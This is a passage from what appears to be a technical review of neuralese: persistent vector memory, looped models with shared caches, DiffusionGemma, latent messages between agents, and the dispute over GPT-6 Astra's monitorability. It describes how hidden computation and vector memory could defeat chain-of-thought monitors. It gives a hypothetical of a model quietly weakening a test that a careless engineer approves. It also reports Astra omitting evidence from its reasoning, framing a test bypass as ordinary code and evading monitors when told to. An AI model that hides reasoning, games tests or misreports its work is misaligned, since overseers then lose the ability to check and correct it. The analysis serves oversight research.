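To teach a model what to store, training would have to connect a success in June with something the model saved in March.

RPMem's equation shows why this is hard. After $T$ sessions, the share of the memory that still comes from session $s$ is

$$(1-z_s)\prod_{j=s+1}^{T} z_j$$

If the gate keeps 90% of the old memory after each session, only 0.2% of a session's contribution remains after 60 more sessions. If it keeps 99%, 55% remains. The training signal that reaches the older session shrinks by the same factor, apart from smaller effects through the gate itself.

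Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the problem by training in two stages. The compressing network learns from one session at a time, by matching the answers the model gives when it can read that session. Only the gate, which has few parameters, learns from long histories. It learned to keep sessions that introduced a new topic longer than sessions that added detail. After one update, the new-topic sessions retained 1.3 times as much of their contribution as the others, and after 60 updates they retained 6.6 times as much.

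In *Consolidator* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026), a 30-million-parameter model learns to carry an arithmetic rule across two context resets, with gradients backpropagated through both. Goo and colleagues didn't test more than two resets.

Both projects rely on questions with known answers to determine during training what the memory should have contained. Someone running a real agent rarely knows that a note from March made a June project succeed. Reinforcement learning on very long tasks might find such links, but experiments have not yet shown this.

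### Changing the model but keeping the memory

When a company replaces its model, the new model can still read text notes but may not be able to read stored vectors, because each model learns its own way of representing things. Zhao and colleagues call this the central unsolved barrier to persistent vector memory.

They get around it by keeping the network that writes the memory and training a new decoder for each serving model. This worked across several models. On one part of PERMA, an 8-billion-parameter model that served throughout a user's history scored 91%. Accuracy was 85% when they switched from a 4-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one partway through, and 76% when they switched the other way. So memories can still be used after a change of model, with some loss of accuracy, at least among small models of the same family.

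The solution also has the long-term drawback that new sessions must pass through the old encoder to stay compatible with the old memories, even if a newer model encodes the text better. A company could switch to a new encoder and recompute every memory, but only if it had kept the transcripts.

### When memories get in each other's way

Text files can grow, but most vector memories have a fixed size. The simplest version stores each key and value by adding their product to a matrix:

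$$M=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

If the keys have length one, reading the matrix with key $k_1$ gives

$$Mk_1=v_1+\sum_{i\ge2}(k_i\cdot k_1)\,v_i$$

The answer comes back mixed with every other value whose key overlaps with $k_1$. If the keys are random and have $d$ numbers each, $n$ other memories add noise about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the size of the answer. With 128 numbers per key, 32 other memories produce noise half as large as the answer, and 512 produce noise twice as large. Trained models can produce better keys and delete old entries, which reduces the noise, but the space is still limited.

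In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), a 32-kibibyte matrix stored 32 pairings and returned over 99% of them correctly after more than 1,500 tokens of filler. This is encouraging evidence that the memory lasts over time, but it doesn't test interference, because new pairings cause interference and the filler contained none.

Zhao and colleagues tested interference more directly by replacing RPMem's gate with simpler rules. The table gives accuracy on PERMA in percent.

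| How the system combined sessions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned gate | 85.5 |
| Average of the sessions' weight changes | 54.2 |
| Latest session only | 53.6 |
| Average of the sessions' vectors | 45.5 |
| Every session's weight changes side by side | 13.8 |

Averaging the vectors was worse than keeping only the latest session, and keeping every session's weight changes was worst. The gate helped most when a history covered several topics. With the gate, RPMem's memory stayed at about 37 mebibytes from the first session to the 64th, but nobody has tested it on the thousands of sessions an agent might have in a year.

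Loading memories also weakened unrelated skills. Across ten users' memories, the model's score on following instructions fell from 81.7% to 77.9% on average, and its scores on school maths and general knowledge fell by less than two points.

### Swapping and erasing

Persistent vector memory must be physically stored between episodes, so an inspector with access to the servers can look for stored state that is not in the text logs, then check which programs load it into the model. Finding it shows that a memory exists, but not that it affects the model's behavior. To test for an effect, the inspector can replace or erase the stored vectors while keeping the prompt and weights fixed, and see whether the model behaves differently.

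Goo and colleagues ran this test on their small model. The model first saw examples of a rule such as "add 3 and keep the last digit". The system saved a memory and cleared everything else. The model then saw examples of a new rule, such as "add 7 and keep the last digit", and the system saved and cleared again. Finally, the model was asked to apply the new rule to a number without seeing any examples. For 5, the correct answer would be 2. The model answered 87% of these questions correctly with the right memory, 9% with a memory of a different rule of the same kind, and 11% with an empty memory. The last two scores are about what guessing would give. The weights and the question were the same each time, so the answers must have depended on what the vectors contained.

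Results from larger systems are harder to interpret. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots that could read vectors from an earlier attempt at the same task. In one experiment, the robot had to remember a colour. Repeating an attempt with exactly the same memory changed none of 388 outcomes. Altering the stored numbers by the smallest amount their format allows changed 11.9% of outcomes, although installing the altered memory may have contributed. So a change in behaviour after the memory is altered doesn't prove that the robot was using the stored colour.

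Luo and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of replacement. One has the same relevant fact as the original but may differ in other details, and the other has a different fact. If $\rho$ is the share of outcomes that change, the effect of the fact itself is

$$\theta=\rho_{\text{different fact}}-\rho_{\text{same fact}}$$

They found no clear difference for the colour task, but the robot was performing close to chance, so there may have been little memory use to detect. The method did detect memory use in a simple program that read written records, where only replacements with a different fact changed the program's decisions.

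Erasing a memory can mislead in another way. In one experiment, robots with a trained memory module succeeded 10.2% of the time, and 18.4% of the time when its memory bank was empty, so the module clearly influenced what the robots did but made them less successful.

The effect of swapping a memory can also take time to appear. In the robot experiments of *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), the robot's first movements after a swap didn't show which target it was heading for, but in all 24 runs under each memory, it later went to the target stored in that memory. Someone who checked only those first movements would have concluded that the memory had no effect.

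*Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) makes the replacement when the model reads its memory, leaving the query, the weights and all earlier computation unchanged. This isolates the direct effect of what was stored, but it requires access to that step in the software, which an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a closed system doesn't have.

### What overseers can still do

Stored vectors are in one respect easier to study than passing activations, because they persist. An investigator can copy them and apply probes or other tools for as long as necessary. But those tools have the same weaknesses as when they are used on activations, and they may need retraining for the memory's format.

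A memory stored in vectors is harder to trace to its origin than a text note, which can have a date and a link to the conversation it came from. In RPMem, each session changes the same block of vectors, so if a user asks the company to forget one conversation, there is no entry to delete. The company would have to rebuild the memory from the other transcripts, if it still had them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that explicit records remain valuable for questions that need precise evidence and sources.

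In Consolidator, old memories also affect where the model stores new ones. When Goo and colleagues removed this influence, accuracy fell from 87% to 44%. Deleting an old memory from such a system could leave its effects in newer ones.

Erasing the whole memory is simpler, and a developer can do it with any memory that is separate from the weights, as OpenBrain's safety team does in *AI 2027*. This is an advantage over continual training. However, a model with an empty memory may behave differently from one that has been working for six months. Safety tests before release can't cover memories that don't exist yet, so a developer would also need to test copies that have built up memories in use.

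Reading transcripts one at a time is not enough either. Suppose that on Monday a model reviews some code, its activations encode the fact that a certain engineer never checks the test files, and the system saves those vectors. On Thursday, the model quietly weakens a test in a file that this engineer will approve. Read separately, the transcripts show an ordinary review and an ordinary edit. If the system stored its memory as text notes, the connection would have to appear in a file that someone could read. Because it stores vectors, an overseer would need both transcripts, the stored state and a way to test how that state affected Thursday's edit.

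Sheffield and colleagues consider a slow loop through memory somewhat less concerning than a fast one within an episode, and they discuss an alternative measure that would ignore loops running only once a day or once a week. Ignoring slow loops makes sense if the main worry is long hidden calculation, since a hundred steps would take months. It helps less in the example above, where a single stored observation was enough. The speed also depends on how many copies of a model share the memory. If a thousand copies take turns reading and updating one store, each once a day, the chain grows by a thousand steps a day. A speed limit would therefore have to apply to the store rather than to each copy.

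## Designs that are hard to classify

Latent reasoning concerns what a model computes without writing it down, architectural recurrence concerns the path its vectors take, and persistent vector memory concerns how long those vectors last. Some designs are hard to classify in these terms. For example, a looped transformer usually adds a fixed amount of hidden depth, but changing how it stores its cache can make that depth grow with every word it writes.

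### Looped models with a shared cache

A looped transformer normally keeps separate keys and values for each loop. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) points out that the cache then grows in proportion to the number of loops. Engineers therefore look for ways to let the loops share it.

In Huginn, Geiping and colleagues gave each token $k$ cache slots and had loop $i$ read and write slot $i \bmod k$, the remainder when $i$ is divided by $k$. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. This worked without retraining. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Huginn scored 5.86 with four slots and about 5.7 when each loop had its own slot, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

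Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, and loops 6 to 10 overwrite them. When the model finishes the first token, slot 1 holds the result of loop 6, and slot 5 holds the result of loop 10. In loop 1 of the second token, the model reads the first token's entry in slot 1, which is the result of loop 6. It builds on that result for five more loops. In loop 6 it writes the new result to slot 1, and it reads that result in loop 1 of the third token.

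Each new token adds five loops to the longest chain of computation, so after $T$ tokens the chain is

$$10+5(T-1)$$

loops long, although no token gets more than ten. With a single slot that every loop overwrites, each new token adds nine. The table gives the longest chain in loops.

| Cache | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for all ten loops | 10 | 10 | 10 |
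| Five slots | 10 | 505 | 5,005 |
| One slot | 10 | 901 | 9,001 |

Even a model with two loops would build a chain of 1,001 loops after 1,000 tokens if it had one slot, so capping the loops per token isn't enough to limit hidden depth. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that this design's opaque depth grows linearly with the number of tokens. The model still writes a word after each token's loops, but the chain runs through the cache, and the words need not reflect it. In their argument, Korbak and colleagues assumed that late results can return to early layers only as text, which is false for this design.

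Other ways of sharing a cache don't lengthen the chain, because no early loop reads a later loop's result. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a model stops after two loops on one token and runs four on a later one. The later token's fourth loop has no matching entry for the earlier token. Huginn uses the entry from loop 2 instead, while a design called Mixture-of-Recursions skips the earlier token at that point.

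*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compares two caches. One copies a token's last result into the slots for the loops it skipped. The other keeps only the newest result, in a single slot. Only this second design opens a path from late loops to early ones. It saves the most memory, but may need special training to stay accurate.

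There is also some reason to use results from later passes. In *LoopFold* (2026), reusing the entries from a first pass cut storage from seven caches to five but made predictions slightly worse, and refreshing the latest 64 positions reversed most of that decline. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) trains a model to share the keys and values from its last round.

A model may still not use the long chain. In training, Huginn ran loop 1 on all the tokens of a text together, then loop 2, and so on. Loop 1 on the second token couldn't read loop 6 on the first, which hadn't run yet. The same is true of any prompt that a model processes in parallel. The chain therefore forms only when the model processes tokens one at a time, so Huginn couldn't learn to use it during training. A developer could test a newer model by recomputing its cache in parallel from the finished text, as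 Wang and colleagues did with their full-bandwidth transformer. If the predicted words hardly change, the model isn't relying on the long chain.

Huginn normally starts each token from random noise, but Geiping and colleagues found that it could start from the final state of the previous token, which saved one or two loops on average. This is vector feedback alongside ordinary text. A shared cache that lets a token's early loops read the results of late loops on previous tokens belongs in the same category, even though the code looks like that of an ordinary looped transformer.

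### DiffusionGemma

Like a looped model, a text diffusion model runs the same layers repeatedly, but it revises many tokens at once. The two designs are similar enough that *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (Geiping, 2025) suggests viewing looped models as a kind of diffusion model.

Google DeepMind adapted DiffusionGemma (June 2026) from one of its ordinary models, Gemma 4 26B A4B. The model starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and improves the whole canvas in up to 48 steps. In each step it runs its layers once, and every position can attend to positions before and after it. When the canvas is finished, the model adds the text to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

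Between steps, the model passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. If $p(v)$ is the probability it gives to word $v$ at that position and $e(v)$ is the word's embedding, the vector is

$$s=\sum_v p(v)\,e(v)$$

For example, if the model assigns a probability of 70% to "nine" and 30% to "eight", the vector is a mix of the two in those proportions. At the next step, the model passes this vector through a small network and adds the result to the token's embedding before the first layer.

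Results from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom 47 times before the canvas is final. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, which is 28.6 times the Gemma 4 model's depth of 21,235. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which reduces its depth to about a third of that maximum.

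But if people can read the vectors, the depth is only 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues tested this by removing most of what the vectors contained. At each position they kept only the words with a probability above 3%, or the eight most likely words, and removed the differences among the rest. With either limit, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science.

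They then used 800 prompts from real users to check what the remaining words were. With the 3% limit, more than 85% of the words were guesses at the final text even in the first steps, meaning they matched or resembled the word that ended up in that position or one nearby. The eight-word limit was less reassuring because, late in the process, the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one word. The other seven are then mostly noise, which could in principle hide a message.

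Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a deep model because their rule is based on a model's design and training, not on tests of the finished model. They also doubt that this kind of analysis will work as well on larger models. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from word embeddings, and that heavy training on final answers might make later models more opaque.

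The 28.6 is a limit on what the design could do unseen, while the 1.1 describes what one trained model seems to need on a set of benchmarks. The test also leaves a small gap, because the shortened vectors still contain the probabilities of the words they keep. A reader who sees "nine" and "eight" can't tell whether their exact ratio affects the next step.

DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 on existing tests. But its answers in those tests ran over many canvases, and only text passes from one canvas to the next. Within a canvas, the final text can omit a step the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" wherever the last digit was 3. In one run the model wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". Someone monitoring this model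 should therefore save the intermediate canvases too.

DiffusionGemma has architectural recurrence, since its top layer feeds vectors back to its first layer. But the loop ends when each canvas is finished, and most of the information passed through it appears to be readable for now.

### Layers that carry a state

In Mamba and other state-space models, each layer updates only its own running state, using the layer below's output for the current token. This state is not vector feedback, though it may sound like it, because it never carries information from a higher layer to a lower one.

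Such a model would have the same trouble as the four-layer transformer in finding the birth year of the composer of *Carmen*. Layer 3 identifies Bizet and can keep the name in its state for thousands of tokens. But layer 2, which stores the birth year, never receives that state, so the model still has to write "Bizet" before it can retrieve the year.

The theory supports this comparison. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) proves that these models, like ordinary transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits whose gates can take majority votes. If a widely believed conjecture is true, they can't evaluate arbitrary nested formulas in one pass. A circuit can merge Mamba's state updates in pairs, so carrying a state doesn't give the model long chains of reasoning. The equivalent shortcut for DeltaNets, the related design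 behind Kimi-K3, is somewhat longer.

*Staircase Attention for Recurrent Processing of Sequences* (2021) describes an older design that removes the limit. The model sends its output for recent tokens through the same transformer again, together with the next few tokens. Results from late layers therefore return to the first layer, and the number of steps between two tokens grows with the distance between them.

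State-space layers are recurrent, but only in a weak sense. Their state disappears at the end of an episode unless the surrounding software saves it. If the software saves the state and deletes the text, it has created a persistent vector memory.

### Filler tokens

A model can sometimes do better on a hard question if it gets meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a version in which developers train special "pause tokens" for this purpose. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that recent leading models can do better at maths when given filler, even without written reasoning.

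Filler helps because each token gives the model another position at which to compute. A model could test a different answer at each of a hundred dots, then compare the results. But the dots don't let it do a hundred steps in a row. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) explains that the number of sequential steps in a transformer depends on its number of layers, not the length of its input.

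In the *Carmen* example, a dozen dots after the question would give layer 3 a dozen more chances to identify Bizet. But at each dot, layer 2 could still use only results from layer 1 or below, so the model couldn't find his birth year. Producing vectors one after another avoids this limit because each vector can carry the previous result back to the bottom layer. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) uses a construction in which combining $K$ items in order takes $K-1$ extra vectors.

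This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the filler carries no information. If the model can choose between a dot and a dash, the choice can record an intermediate result. The second is that the cache is ordinary. In the looped model with ten loops and five slots, a hundred dots that the model wrote one at a time would add 500 loops to the hidden chain.

A model that outputs fixed filler tokens, such as dots, and uses an ordinary cache does more latent reasoning without recurrence or lasting memory. The dots give a monitor no information about that reasoning, but the model still can't use them to hide a plan that needs many dependent steps.

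### Mixed words and invented words

A token superposition is a blend of several possible next tokens. If a model gives "left" and "right" similar probabilities, for example, it can continue with an average of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues disagree with Sheffield and colleagues about these blended tokens, which are closely related to DiffusionGemma's vectors.

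Anyone with access to the mixture can list its components, which makes it easier to read than an arbitrary vector. But its meaning depends on what the next pass does with it, which the components alone don't determine. Sheffield and colleagues would object even to a model that sampled two words and averaged them.

Superpositions are a form of vector feedback, though perhaps a mild one if training hasn't given the mixtures new meanings. DiffusionGemma suggests testing this by limiting each mixture to a few likely words and seeing whether the model performs worse.

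Sheffield and colleagues discuss abstract chain of thought, a 2026 method by Ramji and colleagues. It adds an invented vocabulary of new tokens to a model and trains the model to reason with them. The training does not encourage these tokens to correspond to human language. The model still picks one token at a time, and an overseer gets a complete transcript, but it might be a series of symbols the overseer cannot interpret, such as "symbol 12, symbol 40, symbol 7".

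Making the output discrete limits how much information it can carry. One of 64 symbols carries at most six bits, far less than a vector. But a small message can still be unreadable, and a model that writes a thousand symbols could work through a thousand dependent steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as a record of the state of a computation, whatever they look like to a human reader. The tokens have to be usable in the model's next pass. Ordinary words meet that requirement and are also readable because the model learned them from people, whereas it didn't learn invented symbols that way.

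Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that treats invented tokens like fed-back vectors. They also consider a simpler rule that would count any point where a model outputs only a few bits as readable. It would be easier to check and would still catch most vector designs, but it would not catch abstract chain of thought. They think this might be tolerable because vector feedback may start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller scale of training than invented vocabularies do.

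A model that reasons in an invented vocabulary writes text that people can't read. The three questions don't cover this problem, because the model's reasoning isn't confined to activations, its tokens take the same path as ordinary words, and it stores no vectors. A definition of neuralese that mentions only vectors would exclude this case, and an inspector who looks only for loops and stored activations would miss it. If the model also wrote its notes in these symbols, the unreadable notes would last from one episode to the next.

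### Vectors passed between agents

When several models work on a problem together, they usually exchange text, but they can also exchange vectors. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) studies a team of three small models. A planner proposes an approach, a refiner improves it and a solver produces the answer. The smaller version of the team uses Qwen and Llama models with between one and two billion parameters.

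Each model first runs for several steps, feeding its own top vector back as its next input. A small trained network, the outer link, then converts these vectors into input for the next model. After the solver finishes, its vectors can go back to the planner for another round. The team produces text only for the final answer.

The language models stay fixed, and training adjusts only the outer link. The usual method rewards the link when the solver gives the right answer, but this turned out to be a weak guide to what the vectors should contain. Vectors for different questions became too similar, and they kept more of what the sending model had read than of what it had worked out. Seddik and Fard therefore added penalties for such faults. One of them compares two sets of predictions by the receiving model. In the first, the model has the sender's text $u$, and in the second it has the vectors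 $\mathbf T$ instead. If $v$ is the target answer, with $n$ tokens, the penalty is

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(\cdot\mid v_{<t},u)\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot\mid v_{<t},\mathbf T)\Big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The penalty is zero if the vectors lead the receiver to exactly the same predictions as the text.

The tests covered seven benchmarks in maths, science, medicine and coding. Compared with training on the answer alone, using the same data and computation, the penalties raised the team's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average and by 7.5 at best. This comparison doesn't establish that vectors work better than text messages. The penalties also made it easier to recover a message's meaning by decoding its vectors, which is encouraging for oversight, though the training used written versions of each message.

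This system has both latent reasoning and recurrence. If each model takes $m$ steps and the system runs for $R$ rounds, the longest hidden chain contains about $3Rm$ forward passes. With ten steps and three rounds, that would be about 90 passes before the system produces any text.

It doesn't have persistent vector memory, because the vectors move only between models working on the same problem, and nothing passes to the next question. The team handles each question as one continuous computation, so its work on a question can be treated as a single episode, even though the planner's run is over by the time the refiner reads its vectors. If the software saved the planner's vectors and gave them to a team working on another problem a week later, they would be a persistent memory.

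Opaque serial depth barely changes with the size of a group of models that exchange unreadable data, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the group's total computation. They expect that a company that already has models with deep recurrence could easily connect them this way, and they advise against connecting them even if the company goes ahead with the models themselves.

The table gives a verdict on each design, assuming that no other software saves its vectors.

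| Design | What it can compute unseen | Path | How long the state lasts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped model whose early loops read late results | chains that grow with the text | late loops to early loops on the next token | one episode | architectural recurrence, close to vector feedback |
| DiffusionGemma | up to 48 passes per canvas | top layer to first layer | one canvas | architectural recurrence, mostly readable so far |
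| State-space layers | moderately longer chains than a transformer | along the text within each layer, and up | one episode | weak recurrence, with no path to earlier layers |
| Fixed filler tokens, ordinary cache | more work in parallel | up through the layers | one episode | latent reasoning only |
| Token superpositions | one more pass per mixture | top layer to first layer, as mixed embeddings | one episode | vector feedback, partly readable |
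| Invented vocabulary | one more pass per symbol | the same as ordinary words | one episode, or longer in saved notes | none of the three, but unreadable |
| Vectors between agents | many passes by several models | one model's top layer to another's input | one problem | recurrence across models, without persistent memory |

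## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's architecture

A looped model's hidden depth depends on how many loops it runs and how they share a cache, and people outside its developer usually know neither. This lack of information became a public problem in September 2026, when a news report about looping in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started an argument over whether OpenAI had built the neuralese described in *AI 2027*.

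### The first days of September

On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. The Information compared the technique to the one in Huginn and warned that it makes less of a model's thinking visible. It added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible. The larger worry was that other developers would adopt looping and take it further.

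Many of the first reactions assumed something worse. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, noted that the scenario had placed neuralese in March 2027, so reality seemed to be ahead of it. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company might be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. To explain what was at stake, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn about an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without being told to and investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to piece together what happened.

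A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the computation graph depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Larsen welcomed the statement and concluded that Astra's hidden depth had increased only slightly.

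On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with a system card, a document about the model's safety tests. The card confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI confirmed

Pachocki's statement doesn't mention loops. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred back to the statement when asked for more detail. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping. That would confirm that they use it, but the words Kahn quotes don't confirm it. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

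Other OpenAI staff made different denials. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trains a large "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model would be one of the darkest days of the AI era, and that this had not happened. Micah Carroll denied that OpenAI was using neuralese models. Korbak's remark contradicts The Information's report if "recurrent" includes looping, but both can be right if it means a model that can reason in vectors indefinitely.

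The factor of two is the only number OpenAI has given. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could apply from 50 to 200 layers in a row. It could reach 200 with 200 different layers, 100 layers run twice, or 50 run four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops, reasoning that the stack OpenAI loops is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4's.

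If the figure covers all the computation between one written token and the next, it rules out extensive vector feedback, which would make the depth much greater. But OpenAI hasn't said how it counts depth. A figure for a single token would also exclude any chain of computation that runs from token to token through a shared cache.

Using GPT-4 as the reference also leaves open how Astra's depth compares with that of Sol, the model it replaced. If Sol is half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra is twice as deep, both are within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra is four times as deep as Sol. Anyone trying to explain why Astra is harder to monitor than Sol needs to compare the two directly.

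The table sorts the claims by the idea they concern.

| Claim about Astra | Idea | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| It runs some layers several times per token | architectural recurrence (looping) | The Information reported it, and OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed or denied it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | architectural recurrence (how much) | Pachocki said so, but not how OpenAI counts |
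| It feeds vectors back in place of words | architectural recurrence (vector feedback) | no one reported it, and OpenAI staff deny "neuralese" |
| It solves harder problems without writing | latent reasoning | OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and independent testers measured it |
| It keeps vectors from one episode to the next | persistent vector memory | no one reported it or tested for it |

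An OpenAI employee who posts as roon used the broadest definition, writing that "models doing any circuit computation at all is neuralese". By that definition, which amounts to latent reasoning, both Astra and GPT-2 use neuralese.

The comparison with *AI 2027* was also only partly apt. In that scenario, Agent-3 feeds its vectors back and has a long-term memory made of vectors. The reports about Astra describe a milder kind of recurrence, and none of the evidence concerns memory across episodes. The published tests cover one task at a time, so they can't show whether another part of OpenAI's system stored vectors for later.

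### Whether the depth could rise later

Greenblatt compared the loop count to a dial in a reply to Pachocki's statement. Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but asked whether OpenAI could get much better performance from Astra by running it at a greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of fine-tuning, and whether the design made it natural to increase the depth massively in a future model. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without text had jumped above the existing trend.

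thebes argued that effective depth matters more for monitoring than whether a model is looped. That is a good answer to people who objected to the label, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's questions about later changes.

Extra loops are of little use to a model that hasn't trained with them, so whether Astra could benefit from running more loops than it does now depends largely on how many it used in training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed that number, so nobody outside the company can tell. Published designs have settled on very few loops, but a company with far more computing power might find that more loops improve future models enough to justify the extra computation.

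Press accounts of OpenAI's motives also differed. Kahn wrote that looping reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, while Hashim wrote that it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Hashim's description fits the published designs better, because those designs save memory but not computation.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, likewise wasn't very concerned about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared it could lead gradually to models with many loops. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-authored a 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues in which they asked developers to evaluate and report how easily their models can be monitored.

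### What a monitor can learn from Astra's text

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of the company's usual monitorability tests. After Astra does a task, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. For example, OpenAI might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor reads only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

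The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the positives and clears 90% of the negatives scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

At most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chain of thought was less useful to monitors than Sol's. Monitors also did worse on Astra than on Sol when they had access to everything, but better when they had access only to actions and outputs. OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

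Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. In three of the test environments, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length. This suggests that Astra's longer reasoning is about as informative as Sol's on those tasks. But a monitor can only use what the model writes, so this comparison understates the practical loss.

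The gap remained even for long chains in two environments, one involving destructive actions and the other a set of health questions built around a patient's opinion. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them. Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of omission in their diagnosis experiments. On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's, so some of what was missing from the reasoning appeared in the reply.

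The models' wording also made a small difference. When they got around the rules of an impossible coding task, Astra often described the workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to reason. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described a quiet, sunlit room and then answered correctly. The answer was a single historical fact, so the example shows control over the text but not necessarily hidden reasoning.

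OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, but that the company found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text.

### What Astra can work out without writing

The system card includes an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of how well Astra solves competition maths problems in a single forward pass. Astra's estimated time horizon without chain of thought was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

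Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an idea of how unusual this is. Tests of 14 models on 43 benchmarks put the horizon of leading models such as GPT-5.5 at about three minutes, and found that it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The number of doublings from Sol to Astra is

$$\log_2\frac{30.9}{3.6}\approx 3.1$$

or about three years of progress in one step. The comparison is rough, because Redwood Research used many kinds of task and the institute used only maths.

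The institute warned that contamination (test problems in Astra's training data) may have inflated its estimate. It also had little time for testing and didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

Rohan Subramani also suspected contamination and wrote new multi-hop questions to check. Each model answered most of the 24 prompts 20 times and the rest 50 times, for 540 answers per model. The models were instructed to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

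Four of the questions form a useful series. Each is about an airport named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. To identify the airport, it first has to work out which city the airport serves, from a clue that is more direct in some questions than in others. The number of steps in the table is a simple count of the facts to find and the letters to count.

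| Clue to the city | Steps | Astra correct | Sol correct | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% probably isn't. Across all 24 prompts, Astra never did worse than Sol. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three.

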